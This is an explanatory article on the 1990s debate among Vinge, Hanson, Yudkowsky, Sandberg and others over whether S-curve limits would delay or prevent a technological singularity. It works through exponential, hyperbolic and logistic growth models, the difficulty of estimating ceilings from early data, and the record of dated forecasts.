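# The 1990s debate over whether S-curve limits would delay or prevent a technological singularity

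## Vinge's singularity and the people who argued about it in the 1990s

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human, after which progress becomes faster and much harder for people to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, when he predicted that such minds would probably arrive within thirty years. Through the rest of the decade, a fairly small circle of scientists, writers and students argued about it, mostly by email. Some objected that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. If computing or technology as a whole levels off too soon, the singularity comes late or never. The strength of this objection depends on which claim it is made against, because the participants used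 "singularity" for several.

### Good's argument and Vinge's paper

I. J. Good, a British mathematician at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Chilton, set out the core of the reasoning before Vinge used the word "singularity". His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

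Good's premises don't lead to an explosion without a further assumption about how much better each generation of machines would be and how long each would take to design. He gave no figure for either. If each generation improved on its predecessor by only half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before it, the gains would run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum would never exceed 2. Machines would still be designing better machines at every step, but the improvement would level off.

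Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented his version in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be much easier than artificial intelligence, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

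Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. But he also noted that the computer, network and interface routes all depend on better hardware. A stall in hardware would therefore hold back three of the four routes at once, so having several routes protects less against an S-curve than it seems to.

Vinge also used hardware to predict the date. Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and from that trend he inferred that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, more exactly between 2005 and 2030. The trend is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. It holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name loosely for growth in computing power per dollar. Doubling at that pace multiplies the count by about 1,000 in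 twenty years and by about 33,000 in thirty. A few years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made a similar case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, comparing estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware to argue for superhuman machines in the first third of the twenty-first century.

Vinge reported that participants in a workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, in August 1992 disagreed about how far hardware was from matching the human brain. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling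 every two years, a factor of 1,000 takes twenty years and a factor of ten billion takes about sixty-six. If the doublings stopped after forty years, hardware would long since have closed the smaller gap but would never close the larger one.

An S-curve's ceiling prevents the singularity only if it lies below the level of technology at which superhuman intelligence becomes possible, and informed guesses about that threshold differed by a factor of ten million. Vinge himself raised the possibility of a levelling-off at the start of the discussion. If the brain was as powerful as the higher estimates suggested, he wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further improvement needed. The world would have impressive machines, but nothing in them would ever wake up. He compared this to the "golden age" of the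 biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end to progress in a 1969 book.

Vinge expected great speed on the other branch because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can try out variations in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would gain a comparable advantage over people, and they could use it to design a still more intelligent successor. Vinge expected the change to be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and he asked what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two. The analogy makes it plausible that progress would speed up, but it provides no estimate of how fast progress would become or when it would stop accelerating.

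Vinge cared more about the quality of a mind's thought than its speed. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" meant a different quality of thought, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He used "singularity" for the point at which strong superhumanity would force people to throw out their old models. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, such as zero for 1/x, and general relativity has singularities inside black holes. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word in conversation in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress that kept accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical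 riches, never properly absorbed".

### The mailing list and the symposium

The people who took up the idea met largely on the Extropians mailing list. Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology, and most were libertarian and strongly optimistic. Max More, who founded the Extropy Institute with another graduate student, recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that the two had no money. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* originally held about 130,000 messages, which some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years. Members included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI.

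S-curves were familiar there. In September 1997, one member tried to restate an idea that Anders Sandberg, then in Stockholm, and the programmer Wei Dai had been discussing. In it, technology grows slowly from near zero, rises steeply for a while, and levels off at the limit of what technology can do. Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap* that the member had understood it well.

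In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that people in such conversations rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To keep everyone focused on one author's concept, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

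Hanson invited comments from Good, Stent, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of them sent one. Those who did comment were Hanson, Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and four others from the same circles: Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Growth curves are largely an economist's subject, but Hanson was the only economist in the group.

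### One word for several claims

Two of the contributions tried to clarify what "singularity" meant. Broderick relayed Sandberg's distinction between three meanings. In the "transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable, perhaps by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The "inflexion point" is the moment when the curve of progress is steepest and begins to slow. The "prediction horizon", or wall, is the date beyond which events become too strange for people today to predict or understand much of what happens.

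The inflexion point was an accepted definition of the singularity among the Extropians. According to the Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, which Sandberg maintained, the Extropians' FAQ for newcomers defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest. Some Extropians were therefore waiting for a singularity that was itself part of an S-curve.

Bostrom instead distinguished three claims, each of which could be true without the others. "Verticality" is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that minds superior to ours will come into existence. "Unpredictability" is the claim that people can know almost nothing beforehand about what will follow. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which were part of the definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived and technology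 advanced extremely fast, but people had predicted the results fairly well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom granted that the question was purely verbal, but he wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

In reply, Vinge reduced his concept to two points: that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called verticality a plausible side effect. He accepted the prediction horizon as part of his meaning, and said he had borrowed the term from general relativity as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it.

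Vinge also told three different commentators that nothing would become infinite. Benford had argued that a "resistive term", meaning the glitches and supply failures that always get in the way, makes any singularity finite, and Vinge agreed that there would be no infinity. McCluskey wanted a new name for the singularity, and Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the old name's greatest weakness. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, also expected no actual infinity. Heylighen (1997) believed that several trends were heading for a point of infinite speed in the first half of the twenty-first century, but expected a fundamental transition there instead. Sandberg later collected nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, including infinite progress, which he said few people, if any, found plausible. In *Models of Technological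 Singularity*, Sandberg (2013) observed that the equations of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits within which the theory applies.

Almost nobody in the debate believed that anything could grow to infinity, which is the claim an S-curve most easily refutes. The S-curve argument is much stronger against some of the other meanings of "singularity" than against others.

Verticality survives in part. An S-curve rules out permanent extreme speed, but its middle can be arbitrarily steep, and a society that went from today's technology to the ceiling in five years would take little comfort from the flat stretch afterwards. The inflexion point survives fully, since every S-curve has one. Superintelligence depends on whether the ceiling is above the threshold for it. If it is, the curve crosses the threshold, and its shape affects only the date. Unpredictability and the prediction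 horizon concern what people can understand, and an S-curve has almost no bearing on that, since superhuman minds that had stopped improving long ago could still baffle us. It also has almost no bearing on the transcension, once the technology for it exists.

Replying to Bostrom, Vinge agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity. Tools and design problems would grow so complex, he argued, that progress as a whole would level off, as in Stent's golden age. In his novels he had imagined a region of space, the "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years. On this view, progress levels off because human minds are limited. His critics could accept that and still ask whether better minds would prevent the levelling-off or only make it happen at a higher level.

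Later definitions of the singularity have tended to make claims that can be tested against a growth curve. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, an article in academic philosophy, defines it as accelerated growth in some specified quantity that results in a discontinuity in human history. An S-curve bears directly on this definition, because acceleration ends at the inflexion point and the discontinuity has to come from what happened before it. Vinge's two points specify no quantity, so a critic who wants to plot his singularity on a graph must first choose what to measure.

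### Hanson's complaint about timing

Early in the open discussion, Hanson declared timing to be the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that superhuman machines might appear if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, and that the result would be very hard to picture now. But Vinge was suggesting that the machines would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson granted that Vinge allowed for a slower transition, but he thought this showed only that Vinge was reasonable and did not replace an analysis supporting the fast one.

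He then looked for the analysis himself. The closest he found was the comparison with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. Fifteen posts selected from the discussion, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), record the exchange. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers might so far have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to affect growth, and that they would be most of it within a few decades. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and arrived at a doubling time of perhaps two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had described.

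In his own contribution, on 16 September, Vinge repeated his two points and said that beyond them the form of the future was open. There might be no singularity, a hard takeoff (a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence), or a soft takeoff spread over years or decades. If he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by a future with no singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity, but he gave no argument for this order.

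Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but it now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but that these opinions weren't part of the concept and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them.

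That is a little hard on Vinge, who believed that his comparison with evolution gave a reason to expect a very fast transition. But the analogy gives no rate, so it cannot be checked against a growth curve, and the restatement kept only the words "another few years" from the 1993 paper's dates. An S-curve could defeat this version of the idea only by levelling off below the threshold. The 1993 paper was easier to challenge because it drew a date from a hardware trend, which might not last.

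## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Three simple equations describe most of the growth that people in the debate had in mind. In each, x is the quantity that grows, such as computing power per dollar, t is time, and dx/dt is the rate at which x grows. The equations differ only in how dx/dt depends on x.

### Three growth equations

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = rx, so x grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The solution is x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. If x starts at 1 and r is 0.1, or 10% a year, x doubles every 6.9 years and reaches 1,000 after 69 years. It keeps rising but is finite at every date. Moore's law describes exponential growth.

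Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is now kx, which rises as x rises. The equation is easiest to solve using 1/x, which falls at the constant rate k, so 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt and x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀). With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, growth starts at the same 10% a year as before, but the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At year ten the formula gives infinity, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

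In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human population growth had sped up from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

Population is the classic case of hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to it and found that it would become infinite in 2026. They chose the day, Friday, 13 November, because it was von Foerster's birthday. No population can become infinite, so the curve had to fail at some point. With newer data, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found a hyperbolic pattern from about 1700 to 2000 that pointed to infinity in 2030. That curve would put about 37 billion people on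 Earth in 2023, when there were 8.06 billion. Yakovenko dates the departure from the hyperbola to after 2000, while Sandberg had dated it to about 1970, so it can be hard to agree on where a curve bends even in hindsight.

If dx/dt is proportional to a power of x greater than 1, x becomes infinite at a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dx/dt = x log x, whose solution eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord also points out that a true singularity needs the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If every new generation of machines takes at least a month to build, infinitely many generations take infinitely long, however large the gain from each.

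The simplest S-curve is the logistic, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it in the nineteenth century, reasoning that a growing population must eventually run short of resources. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. The solution is x = K/(1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)), where x₀ is the starting value. With x₀ = 1, r = 0.1 and a ceiling of 1,000, x reaches 500 after 69 years, about when exponential growth at the same rate would reach 1,000. The logistic is steepest at this inflexion point, which is always at half the ceiling.

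The percentage growth rate of a logistic, however, falls from the beginning. In this example it is 10% at the start, 9% when x reaches 100 and 5% at the inflexion point. Yearly gains increase for 69 years, but someone watching the percentage rate could in principle see the slowdown decades earlier, although it is very small at first.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Rewriting the logistic shows how far it falls below an exponential early on. Let E be the exponential that matches the logistic's earliest stretch. The solution above then becomes 1/x = 1/E + 1/K, so when x has reached a fraction f of the ceiling, E is 1/(1 − f) times x. The exponential exceeds the logistic by about 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 11% at 10%, and 100% at half the ceiling. Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, gives a gap of 15% at 13% of the ceiling, which agrees with the formula, and uses it to locate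 the "knee" where a curve begins to look explosive.

Suppose that in 1993, when Vinge extrapolated the hardware trend, computing power stood at 1% of its ceiling and was doubling every two years. It would have been only 1% below an exponential trend, too little to notice in performance figures, but it would have reached the inflexion point of its S-curve in about 2006. Several decades of steady doubling were therefore no evidence against a levelling-off during the period he was forecasting.

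Exponential data from early in a process are not evidence for a singularity, because they fit a ceiling, endless exponential growth and a singularity about equally well. Changing the minus sign in the logistic equation to a plus gives dx/dt = rx(1 + x/K), which Yakovenko uses for population before 1700. This curve also starts as an exponential, but it ends in a singularity, and K is the size at which the acceleration becomes strong instead of a ceiling. When x is 1% of K, this curve is 1% above the matching exponential and the logistic is 1% below it.

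Measurement noise makes the problem worse. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and sampled it at five points before the inflexion point, where its height rises from 0.007 to 0.27. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, about seven times the height of the first point, and estimated the ceiling from the noisy data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the estimates look better than they should, because the procedure assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so an analyst who ignored the data would also have guessed the correct value of 1.

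Even perfect measurements of early growth may not reveal its ceiling. Sandberg and his co-authors describe a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceilings and slow down only after that. Two such curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 are identical until x reaches 1, so data below that level cannot distinguish them. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assuming that growth is logistic, because a logistic curve's early slowdown depends on its ceiling, but their estimate is then only as good as that assumption.

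Theodore Modis, a forecaster who had fitted logistic curves to data two or three times a day for 22 years, was more confident in them. Modis (2007) wrote in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling has an error of ±20% at 95% confidence. That precision is useful, but it applies to logistic growth that is already near its inflexion point. Modis also warned that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. His own forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he had tried to correct for the bias.

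Sandberg and colleagues also found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, while estimates of the inflexion point drift towards the present. They therefore suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth is strongly limited from the start. Forecasts that did not do this have put limits too early or too low. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others kept predicting an imminent peak for decades while production rose. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

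A recent fit to AI progress has probably gone the same way. The research organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a system is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflexion point on 6 June 2025, about five months before the newest of those models was released. They granted that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth.

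A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the proposed inflection in June 2025 implies that horizons could at most double from their level that month. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, released that August, so the fitted ceiling could hardly have been above 6 hours. Lee gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, but with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, so that single measurement does not quite settle the matter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which is critical of the measure, reproduces METR's plot up to May 2026 and still finds an exponential rise. This is strong evidence against an inflection in June 2025, though not against a much higher ceiling.

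People who expect an explosion have the same trouble with early data. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled AI research as a series of improvements that arrive faster as AI gets better. They derived an approximate formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish this acceleration from steady exponential growth. With illustrative values of 10% per improvement and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 29 improvements, even if the observer already knows the starting pace and the strength of the acceleration. By then, capability would have risen about sixteenfold, and roughly two-thirds of the expected time to the model's singularity would have passed.

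### A ceiling and an explosion on one curve

Growth can be hyperbolic at first and still follow an S-curve overall, so evidence of a ceiling is not in itself evidence against an explosion. Christiano, in the same comment, expected growth to hit limits eventually and asked whether there was still room for it to reach 10% or 100% a year first. Ord likewise notes that a hyperbola may fit closely until growth comes near an upper bound.

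The simplest equation with both features is dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/K), which multiplies the hyperbolic term kx² by the logistic factor (1 − x/K). The percentage growth rate is kx(1 − x/K), which rises until x reaches half the ceiling K and then falls. The speed, dx/dt, is proportional to x² − x³/K. The derivative of that expression with respect to x is 2x − 3x²/K, which is zero at x = 2K/3, so the curve is steepest at two-thirds of its ceiling. It then levels off and never becomes infinite.

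Solving the equation for the time at which x reaches a given level gives kt = 1/x₀ − 1/x + (1/K) ln[x(K − x₀)/(x₀(K − x))]. The table compares the four curves when each starts at 1 and initially grows at about 10% a year. The ceiling is 1,000 for the two curves that have one.

| Level reached | Exponential (years) | Hyperbolic (years) | Logistic (years) | Mixed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.93 | 5.00 | 6.94 | 5.01 |
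| 10 | 23.03 | 9.00 | 23.12 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 46.05 | 9.90 | 47.10 | 9.95 |
| 500 | 62.15 | 9.98 | 69.07 | 10.05 |
| 990 | 68.98 | 9.99 | 115.02 | 10.10 |

The logistic and mixed curves have the same ceiling and starting growth rate, but the logistic takes 68 years to rise from 100 to 990, while the mixed curve takes about eight weeks. The mixed curve reaches 99% of the ceiling within six weeks of the date when the pure hyperbola becomes infinite, so the hyperbola gives nearly the right date but the wrong height. People living through the eight-week rise would surely call it a singularity, even though critics who had said growth must level off would be correct.

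This kind of explosive phase requires a ceiling far above the starting level, though. The highest percentage growth rate on the mixed curve is kK/4, compared with about kx₀ at the start. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the percentage rate rises about 250-fold by its peak, but if the ceiling is 10 times the starting level, it rises only from about 9% to 25% a year. If the ceiling is less than twice the starting level, the percentage rate never rises. The equation also assumes that growth has an x² term, and a distant ceiling is not evidence that it does.

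### What the S-curve argument has to assume

A ceiling is therefore compatible with very fast change, and to prevent superhuman intelligence it has to be in the right place. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The quantity on which superhuman intelligence depends has a ceiling.
2. The ceiling lies below the threshold.
3. No successor technology raises the ceiling above the threshold.
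4. Feedback from smarter machines does not carry progress past the ceiling.

The first premise is easier to accept for any particular kind of hardware than for everything that matters. For example, a limit on the number of transistors on a chip does not by itself limit what better programs could do with them.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which a growth curve in its early stages cannot support. Estimates of a curve's ceiling are unreliable until growth is near its inflexion point, and fitting a curve cannot show where the threshold is. Evidence for the premise has to come from other sources, such as the physics of computing or estimates of how much computation a brain performs.

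The third premise matters because an S-curve for one technology does not describe the technology that replaces it. Ge and colleagues show how improvements that each level off can multiply into growth that looks exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. Sandberg's S-curve for technology as a whole would include every successor, which makes the third premise unnecessary but the second much harder to defend.

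The fourth premise is narrower than it looks, because if the ceiling is below the threshold, there are no superhuman machines to push progress past it, and Good's intelligence explosion cannot begin. The only feedback would come from machines that are less capable than people overall but still useful in research. Those machines might find a successor technology that people would have missed. If they only speed up work on the existing technology, they change the logistic curve into something like the mixed curve, which reaches the same ceiling sooner.

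The number of these premises a critic needs depends on whether they claim that progress will slow, that the singularity will come late, or that it will never come. The claim that progress will slow requires only the first premise and enough growth for the ceiling to have a noticeable effect. Even if progress does slow, superhuman machines could still arrive on schedule, because the threshold may lie on the part of the curve that is still nearly exponential.

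A delay can occur even if the ceiling is above the threshold, but on a logistic it is usually short. The curve reaches the threshold later than its matching exponential by ln[1/(1 − f)]/r, where f is now the threshold as a fraction of the ceiling. If the threshold is at half the ceiling, the delay is one doubling time, or two years at the pace of Moore's law. At 90% of the ceiling, the delay is 6.6 years, and at 99% it is about 13. Delays of several decades require either a ceiling that is barely above the threshold or the first two premises together with a long wait for a successor. Modis expects such waits because he finds periods of slow growth between successive S-curves.

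S-curve limits would permanently prevent a singularity only if all four premises held for every route to superhuman intelligence, for as long as anyone kept trying. A fifty-year stall in hardware would have proved Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 wrong, but it would not have ruled out superhuman machines later.

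## Claims of inevitability and the record of dated forecasts

### How certain each side was

Some participants ruled out a permanent levelling-off. Yudkowsky gave the 1998 symposium a list of what he called facts about the Singularity, and the first was "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us." By "everyone" he meant every intelligent species in the cosmos. He claimed that each one goes through savagery, civilisation and science into a singularity unless it destroys itself first, and he thought that about one in a thousand could delay it for long. Nobody has observed another intelligent species, so he was extrapolating from what he expected of ours.

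In the open discussion he went further. He thought he could have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years, given hardware equal to one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would probably need ten years if he had a substantial part of the existing Internet instead. He concluded that humanity already had enough computing power, and he dated the "point of no return" to 1996. If he was right, the S-curve argument had already failed for hardware, because computers had passed the necessary threshold before reaching any ceiling. But his main evidence was his confidence that he could write the program, and nobody has since built a superhuman mind on anything like the hardware of 1996.

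In April 1999 another member asked whether the Singularity would come whatever anyone did. "Absolutely contingent," Yudkowsky replied, since self-replicating nanomachines might eat the planet first. But he thought it would come eventually if anyone survived, and that without it someone would eventually blow up the planet. He saw no other realistic stable states. The S-curve argument predicts another one, a civilisation whose technology has levelled off below the threshold. In his reply Yudkowsky gave no reason for leaving it out, so he assumed that the argument was wrong.

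Dan Clemmensen, a computer professional, had told the list in September 1997 that he felt forced to conclude that the singularity was inevitable. He was optimistic about the outcome but allowed that it might be bad. He argued that progress is exponential between "thresholds" such as the printing press, that each threshold raises its pace, and that people will at some point cross a threshold that lets them produce more thresholds very quickly (Broderick 2001, *Excerpts from The Spike*). Clemmensen said he meant the mathematics only as an analogy. The analogy makes a singularity easier to imagine, but showing that one is inevitable would require a reason why the series cannot stop before the decisive threshold.

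Vinge wrote that Yudkowsky's contribution resonated strongly with him emotionally, so he should be careful in judging it. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that such claims are sometimes true, so people have to watch what actually happens. He also suggested imagining that it is 2050, the Singularity has not happened, and someone must write an essay on why it obviously never could have. He was sure that most analysts would then say this had been obvious all along.

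In his bets of September 1998, Vinge, the person most associated with the idea, ranked a future without a singularity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a very gentle takeoff in which human society and its machines come to act as one superhuman organism. He gave no percentages and called betting on the matter foolish at that stage.

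Sandberg made the most modest claim. He told the symposium that technological growth sustains itself because each new product creates new problems, new wants and new ways to earn a living. This process had been stable in Western culture for several centuries, and he expected it to continue and accelerate for at least a few decades, but he called it "undecidable" whether it would continue arbitrarily long. He cited world population as a warning. It had grown roughly exponentially for a very long time but was heading for about 11 billion in most models, because people with better prospects have fewer children. Growth can therefore slow because people's motives change, long before it reaches a physical limit.

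### Two curves that went to infinity

The Extropians had their own cautionary example in a 1961 article by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, urged anyone who gave dates for the singularity to read it. Part of the article is available as Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

Stine plotted the highest speed people had reached against the date. A runner reached 10 miles per hour in 30,000 BC, a rider 30 by about 2000 BC, and a train 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes reached 500 in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound in 1952, and rockets were taking over from them. He saw that each kind of vehicle improved rapidly and then levelled off, but that a new kind always followed, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth is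 a straight line. He concluded that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and suspected that this was too conservative.

In 1982 the speed record still belonged to the crew of Apollo 10, who reached about 24,800 miles per hour, or 0.004% of the speed of light, on their return from the Moon in 1969. Stine's other curves also went vertical before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He estimated that the human brain has four billion circuits and thought a computer might have as many by 1970. Sullivan found most of these predictions badly wrong but credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential rise of computing power.

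The speed curve had a good record before it failed. The US Air Force's research office drew it in 1953 and, by Stine's account, used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. Shortly afterwards I. M. Levitt, who directed a leading planetarium, predicted a person in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. These happened in 1961 and 1969. In 1961, someone choosing between the curve and the cautious expert had good reason to choose the curve, even though its predictions would soon fail.

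Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, blamed the way Stine had built the curve. It joined four or five separate histories, and nothing in the history of trains or aeroplanes guarantees that another vehicle will follow the rocket. Stine also ignored a ceiling on the graph, since physicists had known for decades that nothing material can exceed the speed of light. When Broderick asked him about the article in 1996, Stine replied only that science fiction was *still* too conservative. Broderick thought a future like the one Stine described might yet arrive, 50 or 100 years late.

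Stine's mistake matters here because he had already considered S-curves. He knew that the speed of each type of vehicle levelled off, but he argued, as defenders of the singularity later did, that a successor would take over. Vehicles had followed that pattern for thousands of years.

The other curve is von Foerster's population hyperbola. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gave world population N in year t as

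N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

At the start of 2025 the bracket is 1.87, which raised to the power 0.99 is about 1.86, so the formula gives 96 billion people. That is nearly twelve times the actual population of about 8.2 billion. The population on the predicted doomsday was about 8.3 billion.

For 1990, however, the formula gives 5.0 billion, only about 5% below the real population of 5.3 billion, thirty years after publication. But its growth rate was already far too high. The formula makes population grow by 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 53% in 2025. Real growth had peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had been falling since. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the formula's failure decades before comparing totals did.

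Alexander Chislenko told the symposium that people had shifted their attention from one growth trend to another: first population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and, after each had disappointed them, computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people pay most attention to quantities that are "just about to peak", because those trends are the most exciting at the time. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

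Vinge accepted the general point but defended the interest in hardware. He argued that powerful computers plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, which is a reason to watch them whether or not they are in fashion. This answers the charge that hardware was an arbitrary choice well, but it does not indicate when hardware growth would peak. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so if excitement follows the steepest trend, the excitement of 1998 was mild evidence that the fastest growth would soon be over.

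Extrapolation can work well over shorter periods. Broderick reported an aerospace engineer's estimate, based on the trend in record prime numbers, of a nearly 80% chance that a prime with three million digits would be found by November 2001. On 14 November 2001 a volunteer computing project found one with just over four million. The engineer was extending about fifty years of records by a few months, whereas Stine was projecting two decades ahead from a curve that had changed character completely in his lifetime.

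### The dates people gave

Several people in the debate gave dates for the singularity, or passed on dates that others had given.

| Source of the date | When stated | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| The "2014 Club" | by February 1995 | 13 May 2014 | about 19 |
| Clemmensen | 1996 | before 1 May 2006 | 10 |
| Yudkowsky, on the list | 1997 | 2008 | 11 |
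| Yudkowsky's T-shirts | 1998 | 2005 | 7 |

Vinge told an audience in San Diego about the 2014 Club, a group of enthusiasts, and seems to have found the precision of its date funny. Yudkowsky insisted that 2005 was a target rather than a prediction, and said that his own guess matched Vinge's range. Every date in the table except the end of Vinge's range has passed without a singularity.

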